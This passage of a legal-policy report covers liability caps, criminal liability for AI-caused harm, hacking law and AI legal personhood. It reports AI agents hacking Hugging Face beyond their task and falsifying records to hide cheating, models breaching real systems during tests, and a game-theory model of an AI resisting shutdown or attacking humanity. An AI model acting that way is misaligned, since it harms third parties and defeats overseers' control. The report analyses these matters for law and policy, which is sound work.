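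Weil prefers to wait for an accident because he thinks nobody can measure the danger of an AI system well enough in advance to tax it. If someone could, he says, the government might as well decide whether to allow the system. But under his formula, a jury must still estimate N from what a reasonable developer should have known before the accident. The accident may show the jury which dangers to examine, but Trout's experts would have to make much the same estimate. With an annual fee, the experts could also correct a mistake the following year, while a jury may get only one attempt.

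The main danger of state insurance is that a government may undercharge its AI companies to help them beat foreign rivals. Taxpayers would then subsidise the risk.

### Bills that would limit liability for catastrophe

An Illinois bill from February 2026, SB 3444, would instead have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection extended to cases where AI helped someone create or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Instead of following the bill's publication rules, it could have agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements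 or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *Bill Status for SB 3444*).

OpenAI supported the bill in the spring. It said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses, and it hoped state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) called the conditions strict, but Lior told Munis that they set the bar "very low" because it is so hard to prove that a company did something intentionally with AI. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible".

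The Illinois bill offered victims much less than nuclear law does. Nuclear operators accept strict liability and together promise about $16 billion in return for a cap on what they owe, whereas a developer that qualified under the bill would have paid nothing. Strangely, a developer could have been liable if its negligence killed 99 people but not if it killed 100. The largest developers could afford to pay for a disaster that killed 100 people, so the bill would have removed liability in cases where the judgment-proof problem hardly arises.

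OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the liability provision as support. Transformer noted that the bill's sponsor had called the bill an OpenAI initiative. The legislature's record of the bill ends with a committee deadline of 24 April.

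OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The law requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo annual independent audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do nearly the reverse of SB 3444 by making developers strictly liable once 100 people have died. It would also bar them from using contracts to shift that liability to others, according to the institute's summary (2026). Without that ban, a developer could require a hospital that used its model to repay any damages. The ban leaves the cost with the company that decides how safe the model is, but it doesn't give that company more money to pay victims.

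## Criminal law when a machine does the act

A company may be unable to pay for a disaster, but its managers can still go to prison. Criminal law could therefore deter some people whom damages would not. But most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, though not necessarily of the law against it. When a robot kills someone, the robot does the act, and perhaps no human had the guilty mind.

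Suppose an AI-guided robot stacks crates in the factory of the company that built it. An engineer reaches for its off switch, and the robot's arm crushes her. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on what the people involved with the robot wanted, knew or should have known.

### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models for such cases. In the first, the machine is a person's innocent tool. Courts already use this idea when a man gets a small child to put poison in someone's tea. According to the textbook chapter *Accomplice Liability*, American lawyers call the child an "innocent human agent" and treat the man as having committed the crime himself. If a jealous colleague reprogrammed the robot to strike the engineer, he is guilty of her murder, just as if he had shot her.

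If the colleague had used a robot from another company, that company would rarely be guilty as an accomplice, because an accomplice must normally intend the crime to succeed. Just Security gives the example of FedEx, which American prosecutors charged in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. By contrast, executives of the website Backpage were convicted after its staff edited prostitution adverts to help advertisers avoid detection.

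The second model covers harm that a person did not intend but that was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. Hallevy's example is a case of what this report earlier called overreach. An autopilot is programmed to protect its mission. When the pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him.

This model is based on a rule that accomplices may be liable for a further crime that followed from the one they joined. Suppose the colleague ordered the robot only to smash a prototype, and it killed the engineer because she was standing in front of it. He might then be guilty of the killing as well as the damage. But *The Natural and Probable Consequence Rule in Complicity* (2014) notes that some English-speaking jurisdictions hold accomplices liable only for further crimes they actually contemplated, while other jurisdictions, including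 Israel, impose wider liability.

If nobody planned a crime, Hallevy would convict the programmer or user only of an offence for which negligence is enough, such as some forms of manslaughter. The prosecutor must then show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger, as in a civil negligence claim. If the dead engineer wrote the careless instruction herself, she is the person to blame and cannot be prosecuted.

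In the third model, the machine itself is the offender. Hallevy argues that a machine can have knowledge if it takes in facts and processes them, and intention if it acts towards a goal. On this view, the robot might be guilty of murder if it recognised the engineer, predicted that its arm would kill her and struck because she was about to switch it off.

Hallevy opens the article with the death of Kenji Urada, whom a robot killed at Kawasaki in 1981. The robot was running a fixed program, so the death does not illustrate the third model, although Hallevy writes that the robot identified Urada as a threat to its mission and removed him.

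### The comparison with companies

Hallevy's best argument for the third model is that courts already convict companies, which have neither bodies nor minds of their own, so there is no good reason to exempt machines. In 1909, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose staff had paid illegal rebates to a customer.

But the court in that case attributed the guilty minds of human employees to the railway. There may be no human guilty mind to attribute to the robot, which is the problem the third model is supposed to solve. Fining a company also costs its owners money and gives them a reason to appoint better managers, while fining a robot that owns nothing has no such effect.

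The comparison might work better as an argument for convicting the maker. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) discusses a proposal by the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend. He would attribute a robot's conduct to the company much as courts attribute an employee's, but only if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. The company can pay a fine and change how it builds the next robot.

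### Whether a sentence would mean anything to a machine

Hallevy would adapt ordinary criminal punishments to machines. A court could order deletion instead of execution, a period out of use instead of prison, and community service instead of a fine.

Gless and Whalen-Bridge doubt that this would deter robots. Deterrence is meant for someone who knows a rule but is tempted to break it, and they expect robots to be free of the greed and emotion that tempt people. Recent AI agents fit that description less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to fail their test if the scorer caught them cheating, yet they falsified records instead of obeying the rules. A machine that had learned to avoid deletion might similarly hide its offences, or resist an engineer trying to switch it off.

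Deleting one robot's software would also achieve little if a thousand identical copies were running in other factories. The maker could retrain or withdraw all of them without a trial, as OpenAI did when it cut off access to its research model.

Punishment also expresses blame. By convicting, a court tells the victim's family that someone wronged her and that her death was not just bad luck. Gless and Whalen-Bridge think a machine could play a part in this without feeling remorse, provided it understood why people call its conduct wrong, could explain its choices and changed its behaviour. They concede that the public might still regard the trial as a travesty. The engineer's family could reasonably ask why the company was not on trial instead.

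Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider punishing an AI system when it acts autonomously and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it. They find the theoretical case for punishment coherent but still reject punishment because it would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to humans, perhaps with wider civil liability.

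Hallevy continued to defend the third model in a book, *When Robots Kill*. Charney's review, *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, takes its title from the defence that a person's body moved without conscious control. A robot under a hacker's control might have a similar defence, and the case would then fall under the first model, with a human as the culprit.

### Radutniy's section for electronic entities

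Radutniy thought that Ukraine's criminal code might one day include a section XIV-2, titled "Criminal law measures in respect to electronic entities", but did not draft it. It would follow section XIV-1, which lets courts impose fines, forfeiture of property or liquidation on a company. Radutniy placed an AI system embodied in a robot "perhaps somewhere between legal entities and individuals", and suggested that the status of electronic entity should meet little opposition because companies already have a comparable one.

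The model doesn't transfer easily to the robot that killed its engineer. Section XIV-1 applies when someone commits certain crimes on a company's behalf or in its interests. The article's examples include sabotage, hostage-taking and money laundering, but not murder. More importantly, Section XIV-1 depends on a human committing the crime. Section XIV-2 would need a different trigger, because the robot would have acted itself and perhaps in nobody's interests.

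The penalties have similar problems. A robot could pay fines or forfeit property only if civil law allowed it to own property. Liquidation would presumably mean destroying the robot or erasing its software, which its owner can already do. If the owner wanted to keep a dangerous robot running, a judge could order the owner to stop without convicting the robot.

Hallevy's *I, Robot- I, Criminal* attributes most of people's fear of AI robots to the belief that the law, and criminal law in particular, does not apply to these robots. A section such as Radutniy's might formally address that concern, but it would do little to reassure people who fear a robot that nobody could stop.

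### Careless makers in common-law and continental systems

Even when nobody intended a death, a court may be able to convict a human for recklessness or gross negligence. A reckless person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A grossly negligent person falls far below the standard of a reasonable person, and may never have thought about the risk.

Common-law countries such as England and the United States treat recklessness as a separate category of fault, but German criminal law does not. German courts ask whether the defendant had "conditional intent", which roughly means seeing that a result was possible and accepting it. If a manager at the company switched off the robot's collision sensor to speed up production, a German court would ask whether the manager saw that someone could be hurt and accepted that possibility.

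| The manager's attitude to the risk of death | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it and accepted that someone might die | Manslaughter | Intentional killing |
| Knew it but trusted that nobody would die | Manslaughter, if the conduct was bad enough | Negligent killing |
| Never thought of a serious and obvious risk | Manslaughter, if the conduct was bad enough | Negligent killing |
| Made a minor but careless mistake | Usually no homicide offence | Possibly negligent killing |

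German law is stricter here than English law because it treats the first manager as an intentional killer and can punish ordinary negligence that causes a death, whereas English manslaughter requires gross negligence. It is more lenient towards companies. German criminal law depends on personal guilt (*Schuld*), so companies cannot be convicted of crimes, although the authorities can impose regulatory fines on them. Under English law, a company can be convicted of corporate manslaughter for a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. The prosecutor does not have to find one manager who was personally guilty, which helps when dozens of people worked on the robot.

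Some legal systems also have strict-liability offences, for which the prosecutor need not prove a guilty mind. A legislature could make it such an offence to run a factory robot without a working guard. Gless and Whalen-Bridge suggest that strict liability is the one part of criminal law where even a robot's own liability might be worth considering.

They also discuss whether exposing people to an unpredictable, self-learning robot could be negligent in itself. They think treating it as negligence might be reasonable when such robots first appear on the market, but not as a permanent rule. For the longer term, they prefer strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault, and would not punish people just for developing or selling robots that learn. That seems right for a household robot with ordinary risks, but is less convincing for a system that could do irreparable harm, since compensation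 could do little to make up for it.

American prosecutors have struggled to convict even the makers of familiar machines. In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. The prosecution argued that Ford's executives had known of the flaw and left it in to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Just Security, and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* points out that federal investigators had blamed Uber's failings as well as the driver's. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

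Repeated warnings can change the outcome. In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a woman in a San Francisco apartment building. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, knew they were aggressive, and they had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control about 30 times. She still walked them without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that, for this kind of murder, the defendant must have been aware of endangering another person's life but need not have intended to kill. A company that kept a robot running after it had attacked several engineers would be much closer to Knoller's position than to Uber's.

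### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Its other offences include damaging computers and hacking to commit fraud.

Days after OpenAI took responsibility for its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the production systems of three organisations during tests. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

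The acts of OpenAI's agents would be serious crimes if a human had done them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the agents would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

When an employee commits the act, a court can attribute the employee's intentions to the company, which supplies the mental element of the crime. No court has treated an AI agent in that way. The US Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and nobody there is known to have realised during the attack that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

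Cohen and colleagues see a way around this in a clause that punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off safeguards on a capable hacking model and left it a route to the internet. But the clause applies only if the person first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, so recklessness about the access is not enough. The clause would cover a hacker who broke in on purpose and recklessly crashed a server.

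Their two precedents are of limited use because both defendants deliberately sent software into other people's machines, while OpenAI tried, however inadequately, to contain its agents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker had sent out a software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars.

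Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes three cases. If a user orders an agent to hack, the user is guilty. If the instructions are vague, much depends on how foreseeable the hacking was. If the agent does something nobody intended or could reasonably have anticipated, a conviction is much harder to get.

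Hallevy's third model might help the prosecution of OpenAI if a court were willing to attribute an AI agent's intention to the company, because OpenAI's agents knew the attack was out of scope. It might not work for Anthropic's incidents, because the AI models had been told they were offline and may have believed they were attacking part of the test.

### If the company does it again

Alston & Bird caution that their doubts about convicting anyone in the third case assume there were no similar incidents before. Evidence that a company had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, went further, telling Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. After several incidents, he said, another would be at least "knowing".

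This probably overstates the effect of repetition. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests a year, each with a 1 per cent chance that the agents break into someone's computers. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent. The company can be practically certain of a break-in during the year, but it expects none in any particular test. Someone who builds a long enough tunnel may be just as certain that an accident will kill a worker, and courts do not treat the builder as having knowingly killed that worker. Repetition is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, and the Act does not cover recklessness about access.

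Knowledge would be much easier to prove if staff saw an intrusion under way and let it continue. Courts can also treat a company's wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), defendants are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. If OpenAI left its monitoring system off during the tests by oversight, it was careless, but the case would be far more serious if someone had left it off to avoid seeing what the agents were doing.

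The same facts might lead to a different result under German law. A manager who recognised and accepted that the agents might break into another company's systems could have conditional intent. A manager who sincerely trusted that they would not would be negligent at most, and Germany does not punish negligent hacking.

### Whether any prosecutor has acted

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charges had followed the intrusions by mid-October 2026. In September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would concentrate on people who create rogue models to commit crimes, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Under that approach, a company whose test went wrong would face little risk of prosecution.

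Other statements leave more room for prosecution. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, though an order cannot remove the Act's intent requirement. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. If an escaped agent did substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

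State authorities have been more active, mostly through civil law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, 2026), and California's lawsuit is also civil. Delaware's Department of Justice has served an investigative subpoena too, as Baker reported in November (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Josh Hawley, who is leading a Senate inquiry, has called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but recklessness would not be enough for a conviction under the present Act.

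### Making it a crime to lose control

Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would close much of this gap. 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the bill, describes its two tests for liability. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Murphy said executives could face prison.

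Every leading developer now knows from its own tests that its models can hack, so in practice a developer's guilt would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is close to a negligence standard, which is a low threshold for sending someone to prison. Bailey instead objects that computer crime law is supposed to treat all technologies alike.

The bill is aimed mainly at hacking, so it would not make it a crime simply to build something dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, comes closer. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. A company could break this rule without harming anyone. The penalty would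 be up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. That is little for a company worth hundreds of billions, so a legislature might want to add prison for managers who deliberately break the rule.

The law already punishes people for creating risks. A drunk driver commits a crime even if he gets home safely, and many American states make it a crime to recklessly endanger another person's life. If two managers run the same dangerous test and only one set of agents escapes, the managers are equally blameworthy, so punishing only the unlucky one seems arbitrary. Waiting for harm before prosecuting also makes no sense if the harm could destroy the courts. And the threat of prison may deter a manager who has little to lose from the company's bankruptcy.

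The main difficulty is defining the crime. Drivers can check their drinking against a legal alcohol limit supported by decades of crash records, but there is no comparable measure of control over an AI system. OpenAI, for example, could switch off its agents at any time but did not know that it needed to. People must be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids, and a ban on building "a system one cannot control" might cover every advanced model or none, depending on which expert testified.

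Such a crime could also make people more secretive. An engineer who might go to prison for an escape has a reason not to report it or investigate how it happened. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessments before they reduce safeguards, because a record of careful analysis can defeat an accusation of recklessness. The same record could help convict a company that identified a danger and went ahead, so some companies may prefer to write less down. The threat of prison also would not deter developers who sincerely believe their system is safe.

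A legislature could create a narrower crime that punishes managers who knowingly disable a safeguard that the law requires, ignore an official order to shut a system down, or conceal a system's escape. A court could judge each of these without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach by making it an offence for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The offence is more serious if someone is then killed or badly injured. The narrower crime would still not cover a developer who followed every rule but built a system that no one could control.

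## Making the machine itself answerable in law

When a machine does harm that nobody intended, prosecutors may have no one to charge, and victims may be unable to sue anyone who can pay. Some lawyers and politicians would therefore give the machine its own legal status, usually called legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have legal personhood as well as humans, and most proposals for machines borrow from company law.

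### Companies as legal persons

In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. The company soon failed, and its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In *Salomon v Salomon & Co* (1897), the House of Lords refused, because the company was a separate person in law and the debts were its own. A company can own property, make contracts and appear in court although it has no body or mind, and it can also protect the people behind it from having to pay its debts.

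Legal personhood has several parts, and a legislature could give a machine any of them without the others. Proposals differ in which parts they include. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. If the law attached a fund of assets to the robot, the pedestrian could claim from the fund, even if the robot understood nothing. If the law gave the robot duties, hitting the pedestrian could be a legal wrong by the robot, even if it owned nothing. If the law gave it rights, it could keep its earnings and sue a vandal.

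### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The best-known proposal is closest to the fund. In paragraph 59(f) of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Creating a legal status of "electronic person" was the last of six options, and Parliament asked the Commission only to study it. Another option would have limited the liability of makers, owners or users who paid into a compensation fund. Under paragraph 56 of the same resolution, responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". The annex, which sets out what Parliament wanted in the eventual law, mentions insurance and a fund but not electronic persons.

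In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. Nathalie Nevejans, who had already opposed the idea in her study for Parliament, was one of the organisers. The signatories thought Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction and sensational news. They also argued that no existing kind of personhood would fit, since robots with the legal status of humans might claim dignity, pay or citizenship, and robots with the status of companies would need humans to represent and direct them.

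The worry about human rights was misplaced, since paragraph 59(f) would have given robots a duty to pay but no human rights. The point about companies is stronger, although a human could easily manage a robot's fund.

The Commission never proposed the status. In 2019 its expert group on liability advised that machines did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing persons. Parliament came to share this view in a resolution of October 2020.

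### The argument for personhood and its weak points

The case for making a machine a legal person rests on four premises.

1. Some machines will do harm for which no human or company is liable.
2. The law can make something answerable even if it is not human, as it does with companies.
3. A machine with legal personhood could own assets, and victims could collect from them.
4. A machine that could lose its assets would take more care.

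A legislature could mostly close the gap described in the first premise by making the maker strictly liable. Some cases would remain, such as a bankrupt maker or an AI agent that has copied itself onto strangers' computers. But suing a runaway agent would probably achieve little, because it is unlikely to leave a fund to pay damages or to appear in court.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in the comparison with companies. The law controls a company by controlling the humans who act for it. A robot has no directors, and if its maker fills that role, the court might as well deal with the maker directly.

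The third premise leaves open where the money would come from. A new robot owns nothing, so its maker or owner would have to fill the fund, which would in effect be insurance. The fund could also shield the maker from liability. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing €1 million of damage, and a guard costing €500 a year would remove the risk. Without the guard, a maker liable for the whole loss expects to pay €1,000 per robot per year, so it fits the guard. If only the robot is liable and its fund holds €100,000, the expected payment falls to €100, so the maker has no financial reason to fit the guard, and a victim would have €900,000 of damage left uncompensated.

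Parliament recognized part of this danger in paragraph 52 of its resolution, which opposes limiting compensation merely because a machine did the damage, except where the damage is to property. A legislature could avoid the problem altogether by keeping the maker fully liable and adding the fund as a supplement. The fund would help victims when the maker is bankrupt, and creating it would not require making the robot a legal person.

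As for the fourth premise, the threat of losing money deters only something that wants money, or what money buys, and can foresee the loss. Most robots meet neither condition. A maker could train a robot to treat fines as a cost, but training it to avoid injuring people would be simpler. The premise is more plausible for an AI system with lasting goals of its own, because it could use money to pursue them.

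### AI agents built to obey the law

No law now binds an AI agent. Legislators address their commands to humans, so an agent, like an animal, can hurt someone without breaking the law. This is a problem for the employer model of liability, which requires a wrong by the agent, because something that owes no duties cannot commit a wrong. The Rhode Island bill avoids the problem by judging the agent's conduct as if a sane adult had done it.

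O'Keefe and colleagues would instead impose duties directly on AI agents. They call such agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights, so the proposal does not include personhood. Makers would have to design the agents to meet these duties, which would include central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on injuring others. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how many lesser laws to add, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risks.

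They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user and it expects to get away with it. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, because getting caught would hurt its user. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but AI henchmen would carry it out, and legal immunities often protect the state and its staff from lawsuits.

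The agent would own nothing, so humans would still face the penalties. People who made or used henchmen could be fined or sued, and in settings such as government, people might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. The agent's duties would mainly give courts and regulators a standard for judging the people responsible for it.

In 2017 the European Parliament assumed that rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics had to be aimed at designers, since nobody could turn them into machine code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this obstacle has largely disappeared, because AI models can now read a statute and reason about what it requires.

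However, an agent can understand a rule and still break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face repeatedly noted that the attack was outside their task, but continued anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default. Their proposal therefore depends on two things that makers do not yet have: a training method that produces lasting obedience, and a test that detects agents that behave well only when they suspect someone is watching.

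*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares AI agents to Spain's "entities without legal personality". Spanish tax law, for instance, can treat an estate that no heir has yet accepted as a taxpayer. This shows that the law can impose duties on something without making it a legal person. But a human has to file the estate's tax return, whereas an AI agent would have to carry out its duties itself.

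### Fictional persons and legal identity

A legislature that went further and gave machines rights would have to decide what kind of legal person they would be. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional ones, such as human beings. The law creates fictional persons and can abolish them, but it only recognises non-fictional persons, whose basic rights come from what they are.

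Some apparent oddities fit this scheme. When a country makes a river a legal person, that person is, strictly speaking, an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the wine was nominally the defendant, but the court was only deciding who should have it.

For non-fictional personhood, Alexander and colleagues use the United Nations term "legal identity", which a state normally confers by registering a birth. Legal identity brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. A court can wind up a company, but if a dangerous AI system had a right to life, its maker might need a court's permission to switch it off, and the court might refuse.

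Alexander and colleagues think the law can adequately treat today's AI systems as objects. They doubt that this will last, because people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, and the law doesn't allow either with an object. They tentatively conclude that legal identity may be the most coherent choice for some advanced systems. Coherence seems a weak reason to take the risk of granting it. A legislature can refuse to recognise marriages to robots without contradicting itself, and an owner who wants a robot looked after can leave money to a human to do it.

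### States that forbid AI personhood

In the United States, Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill in March 2026, by 94 votes to 2. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A bill in Ohio would stop AI systems from being spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* (2026).

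The Idaho section, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and preserves the status of companies. A court there could hardly let a robot hold a bank account in its own name. The section probably would not stop the state from giving AI agents duties without making them persons, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

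Companies may offer a way around such bans. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that someone could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a computer program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this works, partly because many states dissolve a company that remains without members. That problem would not arise if the company had a cooperative human as its only member.

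Some of these bills also declare that AI cannot be conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that this is especially unwise because legislators cannot settle a scientific and philosophical question. It considers personhood a harder question, but advises against a lasting decision for now. A legislature can repeal its own statute, although repeal may be slow, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that such laws close the matter permanently.

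### Why an AI system might strike first

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that denying AI systems rights could make them more dangerous. They consider an AI system that plans strategically, has goals that partly conflict with human ones, and has some chance, but no certainty, of defeating humanity.

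Such a system would be its maker's property. The maker would want to replace it even if their goals conflicted only mildly, because a system that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 per cent. The system would have reason to resist, because it could not pursue its goals once switched off or retrained, and the police and courts would back the owner. Threatening it with punishment would not deter it, because it would already expect to be shut down. A limited attack, such as killing one executive, would not help it either, because everyone else would then try to destroy it.

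Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with invented payoffs. For humans, "attack" includes switching the system off or retraining it. The system's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI system leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and the system face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each.

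A right not to be deleted would not reliably help. Suppose the law lets humans make the system work for them but protects it from the worst treatment, so that it gets 1,500 if it obeys and they get 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer using it to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a surprise attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the system would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The system might also expect humans to take the right away later, since they give something up by honoring it.

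### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court to enforce it and nobody left to bring a claim. But courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other did not deliver.

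In the model, each deal earns each side 3. That is far less than 5,000, but the deals can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI system trades** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But unlike AI systems, the people in such studies could not copy themselves, and neither side could hope to do without the other's labour permanently.

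Even in the model, trade does not remove the danger. If one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other will. They think the large gains from trade make cooperation the natural choice.

Whether an AI system would prefer to trade with humans depends on how large the gains are. If trade is worth 5,001 to the system, it must be 99.9 per cent sure that humans will not attack before it prefers to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure, and at 100,000 about 1 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous, and if they do, their conclusion follows.

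### Whether trade would last long enough

The model also assumes that an attacker gets a fixed total, however much it has already gained. This matters in the article's appendix, where the game has three rounds. Trading yields 4 per round, or 12 over all three, while a successful surprise attack yields 10 in total. But an AI system that traded twice and then attacked would presumably keep the 8 it had gained and take another 10, for a total of 18. Each side would then want to attack in the last round. Expecting that, each would want to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start.

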